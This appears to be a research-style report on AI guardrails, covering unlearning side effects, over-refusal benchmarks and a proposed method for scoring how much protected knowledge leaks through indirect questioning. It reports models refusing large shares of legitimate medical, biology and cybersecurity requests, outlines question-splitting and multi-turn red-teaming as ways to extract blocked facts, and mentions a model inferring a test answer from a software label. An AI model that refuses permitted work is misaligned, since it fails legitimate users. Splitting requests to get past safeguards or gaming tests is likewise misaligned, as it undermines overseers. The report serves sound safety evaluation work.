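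Removing all the supporting facts gave Gemma a nearly perfect score but changed four-fifths of its answers about nearby facts. With plain gradient ascent or NPO, the UES was 1.000, but the share of unchanged answers and the score on a reasoning test both fell to zero. Wrong answers count as broken paths, so a model that has stopped working gets a perfect score.

The minimum cut avoided this collapse. On Qwen, it worked well with all five methods, with a UES of 0.883 to 0.936, but it changed 6 to 14 percentage points more of the nearby answers than removing only the targets did. On Gemma, three methods did no extra damage to nearby answers, but the UES was only 0.491 to 0.700, so many paths were still at least partly intact.

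The nearby questions don't cover the supporting facts. Qwen lost up to 136 extra facts by design, and the table doesn't count any of them as damage, even though the loss would matter to someone who wants to know who Ginny's parents are.

Some of the improvement came from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues gave target-only unlearning 236 examples too, the UES for the method in the table rose from 0.555 to 0.716 on Qwen. Choosing the supporting facts accounted for the rest of the rise to 0.883, about half of the total. Unlearning the supporting facts as well did better than target-only unlearning with all five methods, but it always changed more of the nearby answers.

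### Longer lists and missing paths

Effectiveness fell as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average UES over the five methods was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The score for one variant of NPO fell from 0.996 to 0.485. A company with thousands of facts to protect could get even worse results, although three points are too few to project a trend.

Wang and colleagues ranked the targets by their number of supporting paths and started with the most connected. They suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the paths for the later targets. This ordering also means that the first 100 targets have more paths to break than a typical fact does.

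The cut can only break paths that the search finds. For Gemma, the search found 1,376 usable paths, while a reference graph that the researchers built from the novels contained 2,794. The search found none for 7 of the 100 targets. This may help explain Gemma's lower scores. A path missing from both the search and the reference graph would stay open without lowering the score. The researchers could build the graph because the subject was seven books. A developer who wants to protect facts about the real world has no such graph to check the search against.

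### Knowledge holes

Even the count of nearby answers may understate what unlearning destroys. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for "knowledge holes", harmless questions that a model could answer well before unlearning but not afterwards. They took keywords from the harmful texts to be forgotten and had a language model write harmless questions about those keywords. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 mostly meant gibberish or an incomplete answer.

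Before unlearning, none of the answers scored 1. The table shows how many did afterwards, alongside accuracy on the MMLU exam questions.

| Unlearning method | Answers scoring 1 | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| Gradient ascent with a limit on other changes | 75.2% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO with a retain set | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.6% |

Unlearning did harm that barely showed in MMLU scores. After RMU, for example, the model could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology. The format may be one reason, since choosing among four options is easier than writing a full answer.

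Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to write questions that would make the unlearned models fail. After unlearning with RMU, 98.7% of the answers to these questions scored 1. The researchers kept only questions that had already produced failures, so this figure shows that such failures exist but not how often users would run into them.

The holes were hard to repair. When the researchers retrained one unlearned model on the questions it had failed, its answers to the keyword questions recovered, but some harmful content came back. With one form of retraining, 90% of its replies to the original harmful prompts were harmful again. The other form kept this to 10%, but a new search found questions on which 65.5% of the answers scored 1. Repeating the unlearning with the failed questions in the retain set didn't bring back harmful content, but the search kept finding new holes.

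These were 2023 models with 7 billion weights, but Qwen3.5-27B shows a milder version of the same pattern. With the minimum cuts, its MMLU score stayed within about one point of the original, while up to a quarter of its answers about nearby facts changed.

### The same remedy as a refusal

A filter that withholds supporting facts can't create knowledge holes of this kind. Its cost is over-refusal, which means turning away legitimate questions.

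A developer could use the minimum cut to choose which questions to block, but should weight each fact by the number of legitimate users who ask for it rather than by model confidence. If 500 people a day ask about Ron's parents and 50 ask about Ginny's, blocking the questions about Ginny's parents affects a tenth as many people. Even the minimum cut may block facts that legitimate users need. A clerk can guess a diagnosis from the department and a pharmacist can guess it from the prescription, so protecting the diagnosis from both means withholding from each the one fact they need for their work.

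A filter also has to recognise the questions on the list without blocking others. The available measurements of over-refusal come from guardrails that block broad subjects, so they show the effect of withholding all the related facts rather than a carefully chosen set.

### Medicine and biology

The clearest example is Claude Fable 5, which launched in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model before the August update relaxed its safeguards. It refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and 20.0% of those in PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused at most 0.4% on either. On RareBench, which asks for possible diagnoses of rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the cases and the other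 three models refused none.

Fable 5 had the knowledge to answer. It correctly answered 96.6% of the MedQA questions it attempted, and the other three models all correctly answered most of the questions it refused or got wrong. Its MedQA refusals were concentrated in basic science, which is general knowledge that supports many other conclusions. Rewording the RareBench prompt in neutral terms recovered only 9.3% of the refused cases.

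Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model should reduce what users lose, but Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of the fallback when they used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface. In all 1,945 refusals, the system reported that Fable 5 had handled the request.

Over-refusal this severe isn't typical of medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google in nine languages, and they refused between 0% and 0.44% of the questions. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which covers mental health, Fable 5 refused 3 of 610 conversations and Claude Opus 5 refused 10. Mental health is further from the biology that Anthropic wanted to block, so the low rates there don't show how much the August update helped.

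Research biology is much closer to it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ mainly in the protein. The harmless version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The table gives the refusal rates for five of the 19 models tested.

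| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 |

Refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Weidener and colleagues see no gain in protection from this, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt. Grok 4.20 was best at distinguishing harmless prompts from dual-use ones. It also refused all 15 prompts in a separate set of clearly harmful requests, as did the Claude models and GPT-5.5. The dual-use prompts have a legitimate research setting, so answering some of them isn't necessarily a mistake.

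However, *RefusalBench* presents each task whole, so it couldn't have detected any effect on question splitting. Some of the extra refusals may have withheld facts that an adversary could have combined. Direct tests work well for counting the harmless questions that a wide margin blocks, but they don't measure any protection it gives against inference, so these figures can't show whether Opus 4.7's extra refusals provided any.

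### Computer security

Defenders and attackers need many of the same facts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests for help analysing malicious software and 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack.

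Explaining the purpose didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or claimed authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. Removing these statements from the same requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%. The models may have learned to treat such claims as a sign of a jailbreak. All three date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but a text filter still can't check whether a user's explanation is true.

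Newer safeguards are more precise. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards, partly because it now lets users search for vulnerabilities. The earlier interruptions also had a commercial cost. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

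### When is the protection worth the price?

Each supporting fact that a guardrail blocks further restricts honest users, but much of the protection comes only once every way to infer the answer is blocked. When the facts only suggest the answer, each block may make a guess a little less certain. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any limit on leakage restricts honest users, so better engineering can reduce this restriction but not always remove it.

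Blocking a supporting fact also achieves little if the user can get it elsewhere. Anyone can look up Ginny's parents in the novels, for example. When Fable 5 passes a question to the weaker Opus 5, this fallback makes over-refusal less painful for honest users, but it doesn't protect any supporting fact that Opus 5 knows and will state.

How much over-refusal is reasonable therefore depends on the potential harm. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a supporting question wants to infer the protected fact. Blocking the question turns away 99,999 people to stop one. That would be absurd for a fact about the Weasleys, but it could be justified if that one person might otherwise build a biological weapon and the block would stop them. Anthropic makes a similar argument for Fable 5's launch, saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have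 delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good argument for temporarily blocking advanced biology, but a weaker one for blocking basic science that any textbook explains.

Developers can also reduce the effect on legitimate researchers by vetting them and giving them the supporting facts, while keeping the public filter strict. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, to vetted security and life science professionals, and OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces similar access to a biology model for approved developers and US government partners. Vetting does not stop an approved user from misusing the facts, however.

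The restrictions then hold back people outside these programmes. When Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its weaker Opus models.

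## How should a guardrail be scored in a restricted domain?

The case for keeping some researchers on weaker models depends on how much protection the safeguards on stronger models provide. Governments have published guidance on measuring this, and developers publish some results when they release a model. Most of those results come from asking for forbidden content directly or trying to trick the model into producing it.

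### What governments ask for

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2025, sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether all this is enough. The evidence can include scores on existing sets of questions and the results of red-teaming, in which people or AI systems try to get around the safeguards. The institute's summary of the steps does not mention requests spread over several sessions or inference from permitted answers. A developer whose stated requirement is that the model must not give out certain content could follow all five steps without testing either.

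Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the institute, go further in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* and estimate what attackers could achieve overall. In their example, a hypothetical developer gives a red team a list of harmful requests. The team may send the guarded model anything that might get the information, so it could split a request into harmless-looking parts. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards, and records how long the team took to get it.

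The method treats safeguards as a delay. Write *r* for the number of requests an attacker makes, *Q* for the number it could make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) for the extra days it needs to get *r* requests past them. If *u*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days with the unguarded model and *g*(*t*) is the chance with the guarded one, then

*g*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*).

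Suppose an attacker making 10 requests a day would need 6 days to make 60 requests, and getting past the safeguards adds 24 days. The attacker's chance of success after 30 days is then the same as it would have been after 6 days without safeguards. The developer combines this with estimates of how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much harm a success would cause, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant to get the assistant's uplift. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this link between red-team results and risk estimates as its key contribution.

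The calculation assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly. An attacker who splits questions breaks this assumption by asking different questions, and usually more of them. If the red team splits requests too, *E*(*r*) already includes the time this takes. But a red team that tries only jailbreaks could overestimate the delay. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and suggest choosing cautious values to compensate.

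The closest US equivalent is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, so a test that follows it needs a baseline. NIST also warns that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real conditions.

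### What developers publish

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes refusal tests in biology, some run by OpenAI and some by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The scores in the table are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
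|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safe replies to severe requests | 94.3 | 99.8 |
| OpenAI: safe replies to dual-use requests | 91.1 | 97.0 |
| OpenAI: harmless requests not over-refused | 98.9 | 97.8 |
| SecureBio: requests it thinks the model should refuse, refused | 66.2 | 82.9 |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99.0 | 95.3 |

In both sets of tests, Astra refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless. The scores differ a lot between the two testers, who used different questions and may disagree about what a model should refuse. Both testers report harmful requests answered alongside harmless requests refused, which is good practice, but they score requests one at a time.

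OpenAI also tests attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. If the attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if none of them produces unsafe help. Four private red-teaming organisations also looked for jailbreaks, with more information than the public has, including which safeguard had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. These tests are much harder than a list of direct questions, but they check for individual harmful replies and could miss a series of harmless replies that together provide harmful help.

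OpenAI is aware of the gap, since its description of cybersecurity threats includes users who combine individually permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. The card's section on safeguards describes no separate test of this, but it summarises a longer internal report, so OpenAI may have run one without publishing it. In biology, the company worries less about a single reply getting through because it expects an attacker to need repeated help over many steps. If that is right, the tests should measure the combined value of many replies.

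In its system cards, Anthropic reports separate results for single harmful requests, single harmless requests and conversations with several turns. For Fable 5, it also reports internal and external red-teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5 did about as well on cybersecurity tests as the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, because its classifiers passed the work to that model. This comparison is more useful than a refusal rate because it shows what the user ends up with. However, the classifiers have to recognise the task, so the result might not hold for a task split into ordinary-looking parts. Anthropic says the Fable 5.1 safeguards block the same risky "exchanges" as before, so the unit of protection is still the single exchange.

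Formal definitions of guardrail performance can have the same limit. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), written at a company that sells guardrails, defines residual risk as the probability that a guardrail accepts a harmful output. Its tests cover jailbreaks and disguised requests as well as direct ones. But if a model names Arthur Weasley's children when asked, and that answer is harmless in itself, it adds nothing to the residual risk, whatever a user can infer from it.

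### A scoring procedure

Combining parts of the published experiments gives a fuller test. It isn't an established standard, and a tester would have to adapt it to the subject.

1. List the protected facts, each as a question with an answer that someone can check. Also list harmless questions from the same subject that users should be able to ask.
2. For each protected fact, build supporting sets, which are groups of permitted facts from which someone could infer it. Experts, a knowledge graph and the unguarded model can all suggest some.
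3. Fix what the adversary knows, what tools it has, and how many questions, sessions and accounts it may use.
4. Have the adversary answer every protected question without the guarded model, then with direct queries to it, then with indirect probing, starting fresh each time.
5. Report how many facts it recovered each way, along with the share of harmless questions that the guardrail refused.

The adversary should always give the final answer itself, and it may guess if the model refuses. Otherwise guessing would widen the gap, as it did in Brown and colleagues' experiments. When it works alone, the adversary should still split the questions and try to answer the parts. It should also get as many direct queries as indirect ones, so that the gap isn't just due to extra queries.

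The adversary can start from the supporting sets but should be free to ask about anything else. Some of the harmless questions should be about the supporting facts, because otherwise a guardrail that blocks every question about those facts would appear to do users no harm. The result should also be a rate, because a relative change, such as Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks, does not by itself show what share of harmless questions Fable 5 still passes to a weaker model.

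A guardrail should be scored separately on the harmful content it misses and the safe content it wrongly blocks, because a combined score can depend on the mix of questions in the test. Kumar and colleagues, for example, use a weighted F1 score, which combines the two and gives more weight to whichever kind of content, harmful or safe, is more common. A different mix could therefore change which guardrail looks better, even if neither guardrail had changed.

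### An invented example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a test covers 100 protected facts and the adversary may ask 20 questions about each. The net leak is the number of facts the adversary recovers beyond those it could recover without the model.

| Adversary's access to the model | Facts recovered | Net leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 |
| Direct queries | 14 | 2 |
| Indirect probing | 30 | 18 |
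| Any questions, guardrail switched off | 80 | 68 |

The direct test shows a net leak of 2 and the indirect test shows 18. Without the guardrail, the model would add 68 facts to what the adversary can find alone. A developer who ran only the direct test would conclude that the guardrail blocks 66 of the 68, or 97%. The indirect test shows that it blocks 50, or 74%.

With only 100 facts, these figures are uncertain. Suppose indirect probing recovered 19 new facts but misled the adversary about one it had got right on its own, for a net leak of 18. For paired results, the standard error is √(19 + 1 − 18²/100), or about 4.1, which gives a 95% range of roughly 10 to 26. If direct queries recovered three new facts and lost one, the standard error would be about 2.0, so the true net leak could easily be zero. Facts that share supporting facts also tend to leak together, which increases the uncertainty.

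Wrong answers matter as well. An adversary that answers all 100 questions and gets 30 right also has 70 wrong answers, and it may not know which to trust. The same 30 right answers are far more useful to an adversary that answers only 32 questions, because nearly all of its answers are right. The tester should therefore report how many answers were wrong and how confident the adversary was in each answer.

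Suppose this guardrail refuses 4% of the harmless questions. A stricter one also withholds many supporting facts, which cuts the number of protected facts recovered by indirect probing from 30 to 17 but raises the refusal rate for harmless questions to 26%. Direct queries recover 14 protected facts with either guardrail, so a developer who relied on the direct test would see more refusals and no benefit from the stricter one. With the indirect results, the developer can decide whether protecting 13 more facts is worth refusing another 22% of the harmless questions.

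### Choosing a baseline

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Comparing the guarded model with the unguarded one shows how much the guardrail blocks, as in the drop from 80 facts to 30, but not whether the adversary could get the same facts elsewhere.

Outsiders usually can't switch off a guardrail, so they can't tell what the model knows when it refuses. On OpenAI's 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, but it would have scored 90.0% if every refusal and partial answer given for safety reasons had been correct. Its score without the guardrail is probably between the two. For some of its other biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which removes most of this uncertainty but is available only to the company and testers it chooses.

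The baseline in unlearning research is often a model that never learned the fact. This makes sense for testing whether unlearning removed the effect of some training data, but when scoring a guardrail, subtracting that baseline can cancel out the leak the tester wants to measure. For example, a model that never learned that Ron and Ginny are siblings can still reveal it by naming their parents. If the guarded model does the same, the difference between the two would be zero even though the guarded model gave the fact away.

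The baseline for estimating the harm a guarded model adds should be whatever the adversary could use instead. This may be a weaker model without safeguards, which is the comparison behind misuse uplift, or public sources such as textbooks and search engines. NIST points out that existing tools may serve bad actors better than an AI model would. A realistic adversary can use both the weaker model and public sources, so a baseline that includes only one will usually make the guarded model look more dangerous than it is.

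The adversary should have the same tools in every run. Suppose a new open model lets the adversary recover 24 facts without querying the guarded model, up from 12. Subtracting 24 from the old result of 30 would give a net leak of 6, but the adversary recovered those 30 facts without the new model. With it, the adversary might have asked better questions and recovered 40. The tester therefore has to repeat all the runs whenever a much better open model comes out.

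For private records, a weaker model and public sources may add almost nothing to the baseline, because a patient's diagnosis is probably in neither. The best baseline is therefore what the clerk already knows about the patient, including anything in the appointment calendar.

### Confirming an answer or discovering it

Confirming an answer, as Wei and colleagues' judge did, is easier than discovering it, because the same evidence may fit many other answers.

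Suppose 200 architecture firms could have designed a building, and the model reveals a clue that fits the right firm and nine others. A judge who sees the right firm's name next to the clue may reasonably say the clue supports that answer. An adversary who has only the list can use the clue to narrow it to ten firms, and a random guess among those will be right 10% of the time.

Many published tests make the task easier by giving away part of the answer.

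| Test | What the judge or adversary receives |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' subgraph rating | The protected fact itself |
| Glukhov and colleagues' question splitting | Four options, one of them correct |
| Brown and colleagues' BSD | Four options, one of them correct |
| Holtzman and West's main test | One secret word and two stories to match it to |
| Fairoze and colleagues' number prediction | The range of possible numbers |
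| DecompBench | A goal to achieve, with no options |
| OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench | An open question about a failed experiment |

TroubleshootingBench measures what a model can do, but its format would also suit a test of what a guardrail leaks. It asks for short written answers about laboratory procedures that are not available online. Picking one of four equally likely options takes 2 bits of information, while picking one of 1,024 equally likely written answers takes 10, so multiple-choice and written-answer results aren't comparable even if the accuracy is the same.

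A small hint can change a test. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to find which of five candidates would bind to a target. The test wasn't supposed to reveal that exactly one would, but some early versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

A test based on confirmation can still be useful if the judge also rates wrong answers. In the architecture example, the judge should rate the right firm and other firms without knowing which is right. If the right firm gets a 4 out of 5 and nine others also get a 4, the clue has narrowed the search but not revealed the answer. Wei and colleagues could have added such decoys to their ratings without changing the rest of the experiment.

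Confirmation can also be harmful. A neighbour who suspects that someone has cancer may only want to check. If the guardrail allows confirmation, an adversary can also discover a fact by trying candidates one after another. With 20 questions, it could check all ten firms. The tester should therefore decide which kind of adversary matters for each fact and set the question limit to match.

### Objections

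Nobody can list every supporting set in a real subject. Clymer and colleagues accept that when there are many routes to harm, it is hard to write a list of requests that covers them. They suggest choosing a test task that is unusually easy or unusually close to harmless work, reasoning that attackers who fail at it will probably fail at harder ones. That is plausible for jailbreaks but works less well for inference, because a fact such as a passcode can be easy to understand but have no supporting facts.

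Another approach is to estimate how many supporting sets the list is missing, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose two teams search separately, one finds 40 sets, the other finds 30, and 20 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's sets, so if the searches are independent, it has probably found about half of all the sets. That implies a total of about 60, of which the teams have found 50 between them. But two teams will tend to miss the same obscure sets, so the true number is probably higher. The measured leak is a lower bound in any case, and a low figure is reassuring only if the adversary searched hard.

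Where possible, the tester should check the adversary's answers against a key, because a judge rating their plausibility makes mistakes. If a judge is necessary, its errors still distort the result after the tester subtracts the baseline. Suppose it rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A true difference of *d* facts then appears as 0.90*d* − 0.05*d*, or 0.85*d*, so a measured net leak of 18 would mean a true one of about 21. This correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in every run. Indirect probing may produce longer and more convincing arguments, which could lead the judge to accept more wrong answers, so people should check a sample of answers from each run.

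In dangerous subjects, developers can't publish the test questions, because the list of protected facts and supporting sets would help an attacker. OpenAI keeps its biological threat scenarios private for this reason but has shown them to selected outside experts. A developer could do the same with a leakage test, while publishing the method, the number of facts, the adversary's limits and the results. In its principles, the AI Security Institute also recommends having third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Keeping the questions private also prevents later models from learning the answers from a published test.

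Harmless substitutes make open research possible, but the results may not carry over to the restricted domain. NIST warns that performance on one task may be poor evidence about another, even if the two look related. OpenAI uses viruses that infect bacteria to test whether its models can predict how viruses evolve, and it acknowledges that the experiment isn't directly relevant to threats. A filter built to detect dangerous biology won't flag questions about the Weasleys, so the tester has to create a new filter for the substitute facts, and it may be better or worse than the real one. Substitutes are good for checking that the scoring method works, but someone has to test a real guardrail privately on the real facts to find out how much it leaks.

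A fact that is already public may not be worth protecting. In the invented example, the adversary recovered 12 of the 100 facts without the model, and the developer should ask whether blocking questions about those 12 does any good. If it doesn't, removing them from the list would let users ask harmless questions about the same things. But some public facts are hard to find. If a fact takes three weeks to piece together from old journals and ten minutes to infer from a model's answers, the model has saved the adversary nearly three weeks, although a simple count would show no leak. For facts like this, the tester should measure the time to recover the fact, much as Clymer and colleagues do for harmful requests.
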